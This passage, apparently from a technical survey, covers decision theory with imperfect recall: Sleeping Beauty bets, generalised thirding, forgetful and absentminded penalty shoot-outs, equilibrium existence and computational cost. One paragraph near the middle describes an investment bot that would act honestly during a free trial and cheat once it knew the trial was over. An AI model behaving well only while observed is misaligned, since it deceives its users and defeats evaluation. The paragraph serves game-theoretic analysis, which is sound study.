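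The same limit kept the left–right player in the blue and green rooms at a payoff of 1 when she could have had 2, whereas here it prevents a loss. So it is hard to defend or reject the limit on the basis of payoffs. An evidential theorist could instead compare policies for the whole experiment, such as accepting in both rooms, which loses 3, or declining in both, which loses nothing. She would treat the two rooms alike and still decline, but her credences on waking would no longer affect her decision.

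Conitzer also describes a version in which nobody forgets anything. Two people who think alike wake in separate rooms, one white and one black, and bet from a joint account. The same reasoning leads both to accept the bets. He grants that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality in two people than in one.

### Judging from the intersection or from the bar

Using bets in this way is an example of a more general method, which Conitzer discusses in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (*de se* beliefs are beliefs about one's own place in the world). One works out what a belief would lead someone to do, then steps back and asks whether that action is reasonable. For Beauty, stepping back means adding up her winnings over the whole experiment. The method therefore assumes that the ex ante payoff is what counts, which a person who judges her choices from where she is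 may not accept.

Credences also have uses apart from maximising a total. Zhang reports an example by Berry Groisman, in which an experimenter puts one green ball in a box after heads and two red balls in it after tails. After many tosses, the chance that a given toss put a green ball in the box is 1/2, but the chance of drawing a green ball is 1/3. Groisman thinks Beauty's question is like drawing a ball, and Zhang thinks it is like putting one in. If someone pays the driver for each correct guess about where he is, a credence of 3/5 correctly predicts how often guessing "first" will earn him money. If he instead gets one payment per trip, in proportion to the share of his guesses that were right, the matching credence is 2/3. He can't tell from either payment scheme which of the two is his real degree of belief.

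The case for judging from the bar is the same as the case for choosing a policy. The driver receives one payoff per trip, and he can work out its average without any credence about where he is. Halpern and Pass build this view into their definition of equilibrium for games of imperfect recall. Under their definition, players choose their strategies before the game starts and are committed to them. A driver who judges this way is also safe from the bets above, since he would see in advance that accepting them all loses money.

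The case for judging from the intersection is that the driver has to act there. He may have made no plan, and there may have been no bar. Even if he did make one, someone deciding what to do now ordinarily asks what his options will bring about from here, given his evidence. If the option that looks best conflicts with the plan, he needs a reason to follow the plan. The pairings of credences and decision rule that agree with the best plan make this dispute less urgent, because a driver who uses one of them can judge from the intersection and still keep the plan. But this agreement shows only that his credences suit his decision rule, not that they are correct.

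Judging in advance isn't always neutral between the two decision rules either. In the bar, both rules give a plan for the drive the same value, because the driver hasn't made any of the choices yet. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem based his prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal theorist who plans at any later time will still plan to take both boxes.

### Beliefs that bring the causal rule into line

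Thirding reconciles the causal rule with the best plan when the agent's other choices are exact copies of the present one. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether some belief about where one is can also reconcile them in Newcomb's problem, where a prediction only resembles the choice. They judge plans by the evidential standard, which makes taking one box the best plan in that problem.

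The simplest case is a predictor who runs a perfect simulation of the agent. The agent cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and gives each a credence of 1/2. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore worth $499,500 more than taking both, even to a causal theorist.

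To cover cases without literal simulations, Cooper and colleagues introduce generalised generalised thirding. It applies to anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. Let *F*(*p*) be the probability that this dependant takes some action when the agent takes it with probability *p*. If the agent moves a small fraction ε of the way from *p* to *p′*, then *F* changes by approximately

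ε × ρ × [τ(p′) − F(p)].

Here the weight ρ measures how strongly the dependant responds, and τ is the behaviour it moves towards. The agent's credence that she is at one of the dependant's decision points is proportional to ρ times the expected number of visits to that point. She also assumes that if she is there, her choice takes effect through τ. For the driver, each intersection is an exact copy of the other, with ρ = 1 and τ(p′) = p′, so the rule reduces to ordinary thirding.

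Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box with probability 3/4 if the agent takes one box and 1/4 if she takes both, so that *F*(*p*) = 1/4 + *p*/2. One suitable choice is ρ = 1 and τ = *F*. The agent then has credence 1/2 that she is the prediction, in which case taking one box raises the chance of $1,000,000 by 1/2. Taking one box is therefore worth ½ × $500,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $249,500 more to her than taking both. Ex ante, the difference is exactly twice as large, $499,000, so taking one box is better on both calculations.

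In one of the two versions of the paper's main example, no simulation would fit exactly. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Theodora has to choose twice, with no memory of the first time. Dorothea gains 2 by defecting and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times. In that version, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random with probability 0.2, so if she would otherwise cooperate with probability *p*, she actually cooperates with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1. Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.8*p* + 0.1), so she cooperates both times with probability 0.8*p* + 0.1 as well. If Dorothea raises *p*, she therefore gains more from Theodora's cooperation than she loses by defecting less often, and her best plan is to cooperate for certain.

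No fixed number of simulated Dorotheas could produce that square root exactly, but the new rule uses only its slope. With the weights Cooper and colleagues choose, Dorothea has a credence of 1/6 that she is herself and 5/6 that she is at one of Theodora's wakings. If she is herself, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is at one of Theodora's wakings, it raises the chance of two cooperative choices by 0.2, for a gain of 0.6. Cooperating is therefore worth ⅚ × 0.6 − ⅙ × 2 = 1/6 more than defecting.

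Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever *F* is differentiable, the best plan is one that a causal agent with these beliefs has no reason to deviate from. They suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves as she does, whatever it is made of. That is easier to accept for a perfect prediction than for Dorothea, who has to think it very likely that she is in some sense her sister. Infinitely many sets of weights also satisfy the definition, and they give different credences but support the same policies. This suggests that the numbers serve to balance the causal calculation and are not estimates of where anyone is.

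As with ordinary thirding, some bad plans also pass the test. In the other version of the twins' game, where three simulated Dorotheas would reproduce Theodora's behaviour exactly, a causal Dorothea could settle on cooperating with probability 0.88, her best policy, on cooperating with probability 0.36, her worst, or on always defecting. If the dependant's behaviour can jump as the agent's policy changes, even the best plan may fail the test. Cooper and colleagues construct a case in which no beliefs about her location can support the best plan, provided that the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of herself that may exist and none to being in situations that cannot occur.

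## A penalty shooter who forgets her first choice

The driver always has a best plan, because nobody is trying to guess what he will do. A forgetful player with an opponent may have no plan that both of them can settle on. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with what they call the forgetful penalty shoot-out. A shooter picks left or right before the whistle and picks again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first pick. If her picks differ, the shot goes wide. If they match, the ball goes to that side, and she scores unless the goalkeeper jumps the same way. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. These are the shooter's payoffs:

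| Shooter's picks | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| left, then left | −1 | 3 |
| left, then right | −1 | −1 |
| right, then left | −1 | −1 |
| right, then right | 3 | −1 |

The shooter knows whether she is making her first or her second choice, so the two choices belong to different information sets. Her second information set contains two decision points that she cannot tell apart, one for each side she may have picked first. The goalkeeper cannot see her picks, but he has not forgotten anything.

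Write *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the probabilities that she goes left at her first and second choice, and *t* for the probability that the goalkeeper goes left. The probability of a goal is

G = s₁s₂(1 − t) + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)t,

and her ex ante payoff is 3G − (1 − G), or 4G − 1.

The shoot-out is a variant of a game that Wichardt (2008) used in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* to show that a finite game may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies if a player forgets. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, note that Başar and Olsder made the same point informally in 1999. Wichardt's payoffs are harsher than the shoot-out's on a player whose picks differ. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for his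 game in which she gets 1 if she outwits her opponent, −1 if he guesses her side, and −5 if her picks differ.

### Why the players cannot settle

Suppose the shoot-out had a Nash equilibrium. If the goalkeeper went right more often than left, the shooter's only best reply would be to pick left both times. But then the goalkeeper would do better to go left every time, so he cannot favour the right. For the same reason he cannot favour the left, so he must go each way half the time.

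Against this goalkeeper, the shooter scores half the time when her picks match and never when they differ. Always going left is worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 to her, and so is always going right. Any strategy that could produce mismatched picks is worth less, so she must use one of these two. But if she always goes left, the goalkeeper should always go left too, and if she always goes right, he should always go right. Neither pair of strategies is therefore an equilibrium, and no other candidates remain.

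The natural candidate was for everyone to toss a fair coin at every choice. The shooter's picks then match half the time, and the goalkeeper guesses wrong half of those times, so she scores a quarter of the time and her payoff is 0. The goalkeeper has no reason to change, because his result is the same whichever way he goes, but the shooter could raise her payoff to 1 by always shooting to one side.

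A player with two equally good replies can usually mix them without loss, and standard proofs that an equilibrium exists rely on this. Leon and colleagues explain that an equilibrium is guaranteed if each player's payoff is concave in her own strategy, meaning that an average of two strategies is worth at least the average of their payoffs. The shooter's payoff is not concave. Against the 50/50 goalkeeper, "always left" and "always right" are each worth 1, but their average, which is to flip a fair coin at each choice, is worth 0.

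### What each player can guarantee

Suppose the shooter has to announce her probabilities and the goalkeeper then replies. He jumps to the side where she is more likely to send the ball, so she scores with the smaller of the two probabilities *s*₁*s*₂ and (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂). Multiplied together, these give

s₁(1 − s₁) × s₂(1 − s₂),

which is at most ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The smaller one therefore cannot exceed 1/4. It reaches 1/4 only if she tosses a fair coin at each choice, so the most she can guarantee herself is 4 × ¼ − 1 = 0.

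If the goalkeeper announces his probabilities first, the shooter sends the ball to the side he covers less often. She then scores at least half the time, and exactly half if he tosses a fair coin. He can therefore hold her payoff down to 4 × ½ − 1 = 1, but no lower.

In a two-player zero-sum game without forgetting, the guarantee and the cap are equal. Here they differ by 1 because the shooter's picks must match each other while staying unpredictable to the goalkeeper. If she always picks left, her picks match, but he can learn to expect left. Tossing a coin for each pick makes her unpredictable, but half her shots go wide.

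Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when this gap is zero, so this game has none. It doesn't have anything close to an equilibrium either. Whatever strategies the players use, the shooter's best reply would bring her at least 1, and the goalkeeper's best reply would hold her to 0 or less. Their possible gains from switching therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them could gain 1/2 or more.

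In Wichardt's version, a player who tosses a fair coin at each choice averages −2.5 because she loses so much when her picks don't match. Always picking the same side is safer, since her payoff is then at worst −1, even if her opponent predicts it. The opponent can hold her to 0 by tossing a fair coin, so the gap between these two payoffs is again 1.

### One toss, remembered

The shooter can close the gap with a mixed strategy. She tosses a fair coin once before the game and goes left at both choices if it lands heads, right at both if it lands tails. Her choices always match, and the goalkeeper guesses wrong half the time whichever way he goes, so she gets 1 on average. If he also tosses a fair coin, she cannot average more than 1. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.

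A shooter who remembered her first pick would not need to toss the coin in advance. She could toss it at her first choice and repeat the result at her second. Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can reproduce any mixed strategy by randomising at each choice. The forgetful shooter cannot do this, because repeating her first pick means going left at one point in her second information set and right at the other.

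*Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) turns this into a test for games in which players forget only their own actions. Such a game has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies exactly when the same game with memory has one in which each player acts the same way at all the points she couldn't tell apart without memory. With memory, the shoot-out has only one equilibrium, and in it the shooter's second choice depends on her first, so the version without memory has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

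The shooter can remember the plan "always left" at her second choice without gaining any information that she lacks in the game tree. But if she remembers that a coin landed heads this time, she also knows that her first pick was left and not right, which she is supposed to have forgotten. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies aside for this reason, while Lambert and colleagues regard them as suitable for a player with full planning abilities. Whether to allow them depends on the situation being modelled, since a shooter can use a mixed strategy only if she can write something down before the game, such as "L" or "R" on her hand.

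Even unreliable memory helps. To extend the example, suppose she remembers her first pick with probability *m* and repeats it, and otherwise tosses a fair coin again. If her first pick was also a fair toss, her picks match with probability (1 + *m*)/2, and she scores on half of those occasions. Her payoff is then 4(1 + *m*)/4 − 1 = *m*, whatever the goalkeeper does. This is the most she can guarantee, so the gap shrinks steadily from 1 to 0 as her memory improves.

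In a zero-sum game, better memory can't lower the payoff a player can guarantee herself, since she can ignore what she remembers. But it can hurt her in games where both players can gain from trust. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) describes an investment bot, Bobble, that offers a customer, Alice, a free trial before it handles her money. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a little compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it keeps her money. If Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over, it does best to be honest throughout, because an attempt to cheat could fall within the trial. Alice can then safely invest. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave well in the trial and cheat later. Alice would foresee this and walk away, leaving both of them worse off.

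### Changing one pick at a time

The shooter is forgetful but not absentminded, because she can tell her choices apart. The evidential and causal rules therefore agree. Under either rule, she considers changing her behaviour at one choice while keeping her behaviour at the other and the goalkeeper's behaviour fixed.

At her first choice, going left is worth 4*s*₂(1 − *t*) − 1 and going right is worth 4(1 − *s*₂)*t* − 1. Left is better when *s*₂ is greater than *t*, that is, when her own second pick is more likely to be left than the goalkeeper's jump. The same comparison, with *s*₁ in place of *s*₂, applies at her second choice. The goalkeeper prefers left when *s*₁ + *s*₂ is greater than 1. Only three combinations give nobody a reason to change:

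| Shooter, at both choices | Goalkeeper | Shooter's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| fair coin | fair coin | 0 |
| left | left | −1 |
| right | right | −1 |

All three are both EDT equilibria and CDT equilibria. In the first, the shooter could get 1 by always going left, but she would have to change both picks. If she changes only one, the other is still a coin toss, so the two still agree half the time.

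In the second, she shoots left every time into a goalkeeper who goes left every time. If she went right at only one choice, the shot would go wide, which is worth −1, the same as a save. She would score every time if she went right at both, but neither rule lets her consider that. This is a bad result for both rules, because −1 is the worst payoff in the game and she could guarantee herself 0 by tossing coins.

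On the three-exit road, the causal driver's plan of always exiting depended on his never making a mistake. Allowing for mistakes does not reliably help the shooter. Suppose she goes right by accident 1% of the time at each choice, and the goalkeeper does so 2% of the time. Then *s*₂ = 0.99 is greater than *t* = 0.98, and she strictly prefers to keep going left. If the goalkeeper makes fewer mistakes than she does, she prefers to go right. With Wichardt's payoffs, she prefers to keep going left even if the goalkeeper makes no mistakes, because going right once would turn a loss of 1 into a loss of 5.

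### Two teammates

The shoot-out can also describe three people who forget nothing. One member of a team picks a side before the whistle, and a teammate who cannot see or hear the first picks a side before the kick. Each gets 3 for a goal and −1 otherwise. Neither knows what the other picks, just as the shooter doesn't know at one choice what she does at the other.

As in the earlier comparison with a team, the EDT equilibria of the shoot-out are the Nash equilibria of this three-player game. Each of the three players chooses only once and so has no earlier choice to forget. Nash's theorem therefore guarantees that an EDT equilibrium exists, though not necessarily a good one, even when the game between the forgetful shooter and the goalkeeper has no Nash equilibrium.

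Whether it is reasonable to stay at a bad equilibrium depends on who could change both picks. Lambert and colleagues agree with Aumann, Hart and Perry that a forgetful player may judge only the action in front of her. They consider this especially apt for organisations whose members cannot coordinate, and it is hard to fault for two teammates who have never met. It is less convincing for a single shooter walking up to the penalty spot, because she can decide to go right both times and do so without remembering her first pick.

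Teammates who meet before the match could make the same decision together. If they can also toss a coin in private and remember the result, they have the mixed strategy as well:

| What the teammates can arrange beforehand | Equilibria with the goalkeeper | Team's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | three | 0 or −1 |
| A joint plan, but no shared coin toss | none | – |
| A joint plan based on a secret coin toss | one | 1 |

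Letting the teammates plan jointly without a coin removes every equilibrium, because they can now abandon any combination that serves them badly, and the goalkeeper can respond to whatever plan they adopt instead. The secret toss restores an equilibrium because it lets the teammates match each other without the goalkeeper knowing which side they have agreed on.

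## A penalty shooter who cannot tell her two choices apart

The forgetful shooter knows whether she is making her first or second pick. Suppose she loses that knowledge too, so the moments before the whistle and before the kick look the same to her. She is now absentminded, with one information set that she passes through twice on every penalty. Her behavioural strategy is the probability *s* that she goes left, and she uses it at both picks. Tewolde and colleagues use this shoot-out to show that a game with an opponent may have no EDT equilibrium.

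They also let one payoff vary. When the shooter goes left twice and the goalkeeper goes left as well, she gets λ, which need not be the −1 of an ordinary save:

| Shooter's picks | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| left twice | λ | 3 |
| right twice | 3 | −1 |
| one of each | −1 | −1 |

The game is easier to follow in terms of her chance of scoring. Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 4 turns 3 into 1, −1 into 0 and λ into λ′ = (λ + 1)/4, without changing which strategy is best for either player. For λ between −1 and 3, λ′ can stand for the probability that a shot to the left goes in even though the goalkeeper guessed left. If he goes left with probability *t*, her chance of scoring is

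U(s, t) = s²(λ′t + 1 − t) + (1 − s)²t.

The first term covers shots to the left and the second covers shots to the right, which go in only if he jumps left.

Every penalty includes exactly two picks, so thirders and halfers agree that the shooter should have a credence of 1/2 in being at each pick. If the evidential and causal rules lead to different choices, the difference cannot come from her beliefs about which pick she is at.

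### The threshold at 3

Each player has only one information set, so an EDT deviation replaces the player's whole strategy. The EDT equilibria are therefore the same as the Nash equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the game has such an equilibrium if and only if λ is at least 3.

Take the case where λ is at least 3, so that λ′ is at least 1. If the goalkeeper goes left instead of right, he changes *U* by

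s²(λ′ − 1) + (1 − s)²,

which is never negative. Going right is therefore at least as good for him whatever the shooter does. Her best reply is to go left every time, for a payoff of 3, and neither player has a reason to change. At λ = 3 exactly, she scores whichever way he jumps, so he gains nothing by moving to the left.

Now suppose λ is below 3, so that jumping left is of some use against a shot to the left. If the shooter always goes left, the goalkeeper's only best reply is to go left. Her only best reply to that is to always go right, his only best reply is then to go right, and hers is to always go left again. If either player used a definite strategy, the other would have to use the single best reply to it, and the first player would then do better by switching. So both players must randomise in equilibrium.

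That leaves values of *s* and *t* strictly between 0 and 1. Multiplying out the formula gives

U = (λ′t + 1)s² − 2ts + t,

whose slope in *s* is 2(λ′t + 1)s − 2t. If some *s* between 0 and 1 were the shooter's best reply, the slope there would have to be zero, so that

(λ′t + 1)s = t.

Both *s* and *t* are positive, so λ′t + 1 must be positive too. Since λ′t + 1 is the coefficient of s², the curve bends upwards and its flat point is a minimum. There the shooter scores with probability t − t²/(λ′t + 1), whereas she would score with probability *t* by always going right. Any mixture with zero slope is therefore the worst she could choose, so the game has no EDT equilibrium.

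### Where a causal shooter can stop

Tewolde and colleagues use the game only to test the evidential rule, but its CDT equilibria follow from a short calculation, done here for λ = −1, where a save is worth the same on either side. A causal shooter expects to go left at her other pick with probability *s*, whatever she does at this one. Going left now scores with probability s(1 − t), and going right with probability (1 − s)t. She therefore prefers left if *s* is greater than *t* and right if *s* is less than *t*. The goalkeeper prefers left if *s* is greater than 1/2 and right if *s* is less than 1/2.

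If *s* is above 1/2, he goes left for certain, so *t* = 1. She then prefers right unless *s* is also 1. By the same reasoning, if *s* is below 1/2, both *s* and *t* must be 0. If *s* is exactly 1/2, she must be indifferent between her actions, which requires *t* = 1/2. The game therefore has three CDT equilibria:

| s | t | Shooter's payoff | Payoff of her best policy against this goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
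| 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

The forgetful shooter, who could tell her picks apart, had the same three equilibria with the same payoffs. Being unable to tell them apart changes nothing here for a causal shooter, because she holds the other pick fixed either way. It removes all three equilibria for an evidential shooter, because she now expects any change at one pick to happen at both. When everyone tosses fair coins, she would rather always shoot to one side and get 1. When she and the goalkeeper both go left, she would rather go right twice and get 3.

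A bad equilibrium remains even without the tie that a causal theorist might blame for the equilibria worth −1. When both players always go left, switching to the right at one pick only replaces a save with a wide shot, so the shooter is indifferent. Setting λ = 0 removes this tie. She then gets 0 if both players go left and −1 if she goes right at one pick, so she strictly prefers to stay left. The goalkeeper also strictly prefers to stay left, because she would get 3 if he went right. With the goalkeeper still going left, she would get 3 by going right at both picks.

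This version of the game has four CDT equilibria, here rounded to two decimal places:

| s | t | Shooter's payoff | Payoff of her best policy against this goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 1.48 |
| 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

In the third row, the goalkeeper always goes left and the shooter goes left with probability 0.8. If she goes left now, she gets 0 when her other pick is left and −1 when it is right, for an average of −0.20. If she goes right now, she gets 3 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8, which also averages −0.20. She is therefore indifferent between left and right at each pick, although always going right would score every time.

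The shooter could guarantee herself 0.15 in this game, whatever the goalkeeper did, by going left with probability 0.54. Three of the four equilibria give her less.

### Why the driver settles and the shooter does not

The driver on the two-exit road is also absentminded, and he also randomises, but both rules support his plan of continuing with probability 2/3. The difference is in the shape of his ex ante payoff. The table sets it beside the shooter's payoff with λ = −1, against a goalkeeper who tosses a fair coin:

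| Probability of continuing, or of going left | Driver | Shooter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1.31 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The driver has to do different things at the two intersections to get home, and a coin flip makes that possible. The shooter scores only if she does the same thing at both picks, so a coin flip makes her fail half the time. As the probability of choosing one option increases, the driver's expected payoff rises to a peak and then falls, while the shooter's falls to a minimum and then rises. A causal player can stop wherever the slope is zero, which includes both the driver's peak and the shooter's minimum.

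The shoot-out has no EDT equilibrium because it combines absentmindedness, a valley and an opponent who makes each end of the valley a bad place to stay. A valley alone does not stop an evidential player from settling. The left–right player, who got 2 for going right twice and 1 for going left twice, also had a valley, but she could go to the higher end and stay there. The shooter cannot, because the goalkeeper moves to meet her. If a player faces an opponent but is never absentminded, the two rules agree and the game always has an EDT equilibrium.

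Lambert and colleagues find the same combination in a car chase. An absentminded driver is fleeing from a policeman, who can wait for her at the first exit or further along the motorway. She escapes, for a payoff of 1, if she leaves at the first exit while he waits on the motorway, or stays on the motorway while he waits at the exit. A camera watches the second exit, so she is sure to be caught there. Being caught is worth 0 to her. If she continues with probability *p* and he waits at the first exit with probability *q*, her payoff is

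p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

The camera reverses the original driver's problem. Continuing once and then exiting took him home, but here it is the only course that always fails. The curve is convex in *p*, so she does best with a definite plan, but the policeman can counter any definite plan. The chase therefore has no Nash equilibrium, and so no EDT equilibrium.

The game does have a CDT equilibrium, in which she continues with probability 0.62 and he waits at the exit with probability 0.45. She then escapes 38% of the time, but she would escape 55% of the time against the same policeman if she always took the first exit.

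*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* gives a third case, a version of matching pennies. Bob has a coin that starts heads up, and he may turn it over or leave it. If he leaves it, he sees heads again, cannot remember whether he has already chosen, and chooses a second time. Here too, the penalty is for acting differently on the two visits, and Bob loses 2 if he leaves the coin and then turns it. The paper attributes the lack of an equilibrium to gaps in the set of best replies, because two definite plans can both be best when no mixture of them is. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, does not allow such gaps.

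### Why the causal rule always has an equilibrium

Every finite game has an equilibrium for causal players. Lambert and colleagues prove this by turning the absentminded player into several agents, one for each time a single play can pass through her information set. The shooter becomes two agents, who both receive her payoff. A random draw decides which of them picks first, and neither learns the result.

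This generalises Gilboa's pair of agents for the driver. Each agent moves at most once, so no agent in the new game has anything to forget. An agent who changes her action changes it on one visit only, which is the change the shooter evaluates under the causal rule. So if the new game has an equilibrium in which the shooter's two agents use the same probabilities, those probabilities give a CDT equilibrium of the original game. The agents must match because a behavioural strategy requires the same probabilities on every visit.

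Lambert and colleagues show that a matching equilibrium exists by adapting an argument that John Nash used in 1951. Starting from any strategies, they raise the probability of every action that would do better than the agent's current mixture, with a larger increase for a larger gain. They then scale each agent's probabilities so that they again add up to 1. This adjustment is continuous, meaning that slightly different strategies lead to slightly different results. It also treats the two agents alike, so if their strategies match before it, they match afterwards. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the adjustment leaves at least one combination of matching strategies unchanged.

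Nobody can gain at that combination. An agent's current payoff is an average of the payoffs of the actions she uses, so at least one of these actions does no better than the average. If some other action did better than the average, the adjustment would take probability away from the first action, and the combination would change.

Tewolde and colleagues apply the same adjustment directly to the original player, without splitting her up. For each action, let its gain be the amount by which its causal estimate exceeds her current payoff, or 0 if it does not. The new probability of the action is then

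(old probability + its gain) / (1 + sum of all gains).

Suppose the shooter with λ = −1 goes left with probability 0.6 against a goalkeeper who tosses a fair coin. On the rescaled payoffs, going left gains her 0.08 and going right gains her nothing, so her new probability of going left is 0.68/1.08, or about 0.63. The adjustment moves her further from the equilibrium at 1/2. Brouwer's theorem shows that an equilibrium exists, but not that players who keep improving their strategies would reach it.

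The same calculation shows why the argument fails for the evidential rule. If both players toss fair coins, the shooter scores a quarter of the time. Always going left would raise that to a half, and so would always going right, so each action has a gain of 1/4 under the evidential rule. The adjustment keeps her probability of each action at (1/2 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/2) = 1/2. She is therefore at a fixed point, even though her mixture is worse than either action in it. This cannot happen under the causal rule, because the values of the actions she uses average out to her current payoff and so cannot all exceed it.

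Lambert and colleagues prove the stronger result that at least one CDT equilibrium is a limit of equilibria in games where players have some chance of taking any action by mistake. Their proof uses credences based on counting visits, and they leave open whether an equilibrium always exists under other ways of forming beliefs. The theorem therefore does not guarantee an equilibrium for an absentminded player who combines the causal rule with halfing.

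### What a missing equilibrium means

Lambert and colleagues take the game's lack of a Nash equilibrium as a sign that the classical concept does not suit forgetful players. They think it wrongly assumes that a player who reconsiders at an information set can also change what she does on later visits. They say the same assumption is why Piccione and Rubinstein's driver wants to abandon his plan.

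This diagnosis seems to be only partly right. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver revised his later choices but kept the credence that came from his earlier ones. An evidential driver revises all his choices together, and he keeps to 2/3. So letting a player change her choice at every visit at once does not by itself make her plans unstable. The shooter's plans are unstable because she needs her picks to match and faces someone who wants to predict them.

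Lambert and colleagues also give a more practical argument. If every game has an equilibrium, a theorist can make a prediction in every game, whereas if part of a game lacks one, that can undermine the analysis of the rest. They illustrate this with a longer version of the car chase, in which the driver can surrender before she reaches the motorway, giving both players a payoff of 0. If she flees, the policeman can ram her car, giving each of them a payoff of −1, or let the chase continue as before. This longer game has a Nash equilibrium, but only because the players never reach the motorway. The driver surrenders because the policeman is prepared to ram her, although he would be foolish to do it. Under the causal rule, the game has a more believable equilibrium in which she flees and he does not ram her.

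A theorist can also reach that conclusion without the causal rule. On the motorway, the driver can guarantee an escape probability of at least 0.38 by continuing with probability 0.62, and the policeman can keep it to at most 0.5 by tossing a fair coin between his two posts. If he lets her drive on, fleeing is therefore better for her than surrendering. He can keep his expected loss from letting her drive on to at most 0.5, which is better for him than a crash. The players can see this without an equilibrium on the motorway, although they cannot forecast the chase exactly.

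If λ = −1 and the shooter thinks the goalkeeper covers one side less than the other, then under the evidential rule she should always shoot to that side. But the game has no pair of expectations that both players could hold while each knows what the other expects. If the goalkeeper can work out which side she will choose, he will cover it, and if she can work that out, she will choose the other side.

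Against a goalkeeper who tosses a fair coin, always going left and always going right are equally good. To do better than tossing a coin herself, the shooter needs a way of breaking this tie that gives the same answer at both picks. The goalkeeper couldn't predict a private coin toss, but she can't rely on remembering the result. She could rely on an argument, such as "when in doubt, go left", because she can repeat it at the second pick. But the goalkeeper can predict anything she can reproduce by reasoning alone, which supports the reading on which the missing equilibrium is a fact about the game.

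The two established ways of restoring an equilibrium each change one side of this problem. Halpern and Pass have the player choose whole strategies, and they let her draw one at random before the game and then follow it, so she has a secret that lasts for both picks. Lambert and colleagues have her choose single actions, so she never considers changing both picks. An evidential shooter restricted to behavioural strategies has no such secret, and she does consider changing both picks.

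As in the forgetful shoot-out, the causal treatment suits two teammates who each make one pick better than it suits one person who makes both. Halpern and Pass note that Piccione and Rubinstein saw little reason to assume that a player has no control over her later choices. With λ = 0, a lone causal shooter would keep shooting left at a goalkeeper who always goes left, and this would count as an equilibrium, even though the reasoning that leads her to consider going right at one pick would be equally available at the other. The evidential rule, which finds no equilibrium, describes her situation better than the causal rule, which finds four.

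A plain yes or no to the question of existence can still exaggerate the trouble. The seriousness of the instability depends on the gap between what the shooter can guarantee herself and what the goalkeeper can hold her down to. These values follow from the formula for *U*:

| λ | Most the shooter can guarantee | Lowest the goalkeeper can hold her to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 1.14 |
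| 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| 2.9 | 2.900 | 2.902 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that when the gap is small, the players have strategies from which neither can gain more than the size of the gap by switching. At λ = 2.9, if the shooter always goes left and the goalkeeper goes left with probability 0.976, she can gain nothing by switching and he can gain only about 0.002 by always going left. The game has no EDT equilibrium, but neither player would have much reason to care. At λ = −1, the gap is as wide as in the forgetful shoot-out, and whatever strategies the players choose, at least one of them could gain 1/2 or more by switching.

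## How hard it is to compute what each rule recommends

The driver and the shooter each have one probability to choose, so they can do their calculations by hand. A player with thousands of information sets needs a computer, and the decision rule affects how long the computation takes.

### Checking a plan

Under the causal rule, a player can check whether her plan is an equilibrium by computing just one sum for each action at each information set. She can ignore mixtures of actions because the estimated gain is linear. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer can work out all the sums in two passes through the game tree. On the way down it calculates the probability of reaching each decision point, and on the way up it calculates the expected payoff from there.

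Under the evidential rule, she has to compare her plan with every possible set of probabilities at the information set. Her ex ante payoff is a polynomial in those probabilities and can have many peaks. If she has only two actions, the polynomial has one variable, and a computer can quickly find its highest point. If she has more, Tewolde and colleagues know of no easy way to make this comparison.

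An invented game shows the difficulty. A player twice names one of the guests at a large party and can't tell the two occasions apart. She gets 1 if she names two different guests who know each other, and 0 otherwise. If she picks at random each time from *k* guests who all know one another, her expected payoff is 1 − 1/*k*. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that no strategy does better than picking at random from the largest such group. An evidential player therefore can't be sure her plan is the best one until she knows the size of that group, and finding it is a famously hard problem.

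A causal player can settle on any group of guests who all know one another, as long as no other guest knows all of them. Suppose she picks at random from such a group of three, for a payoff of 2/3. Anyone outside the group knows at most two of its members, so naming an outsider once is also worth at most 2/3. She can check this quickly, but she may be missing a group of twenty who all know one another, which would be worth 0.95.

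### One player

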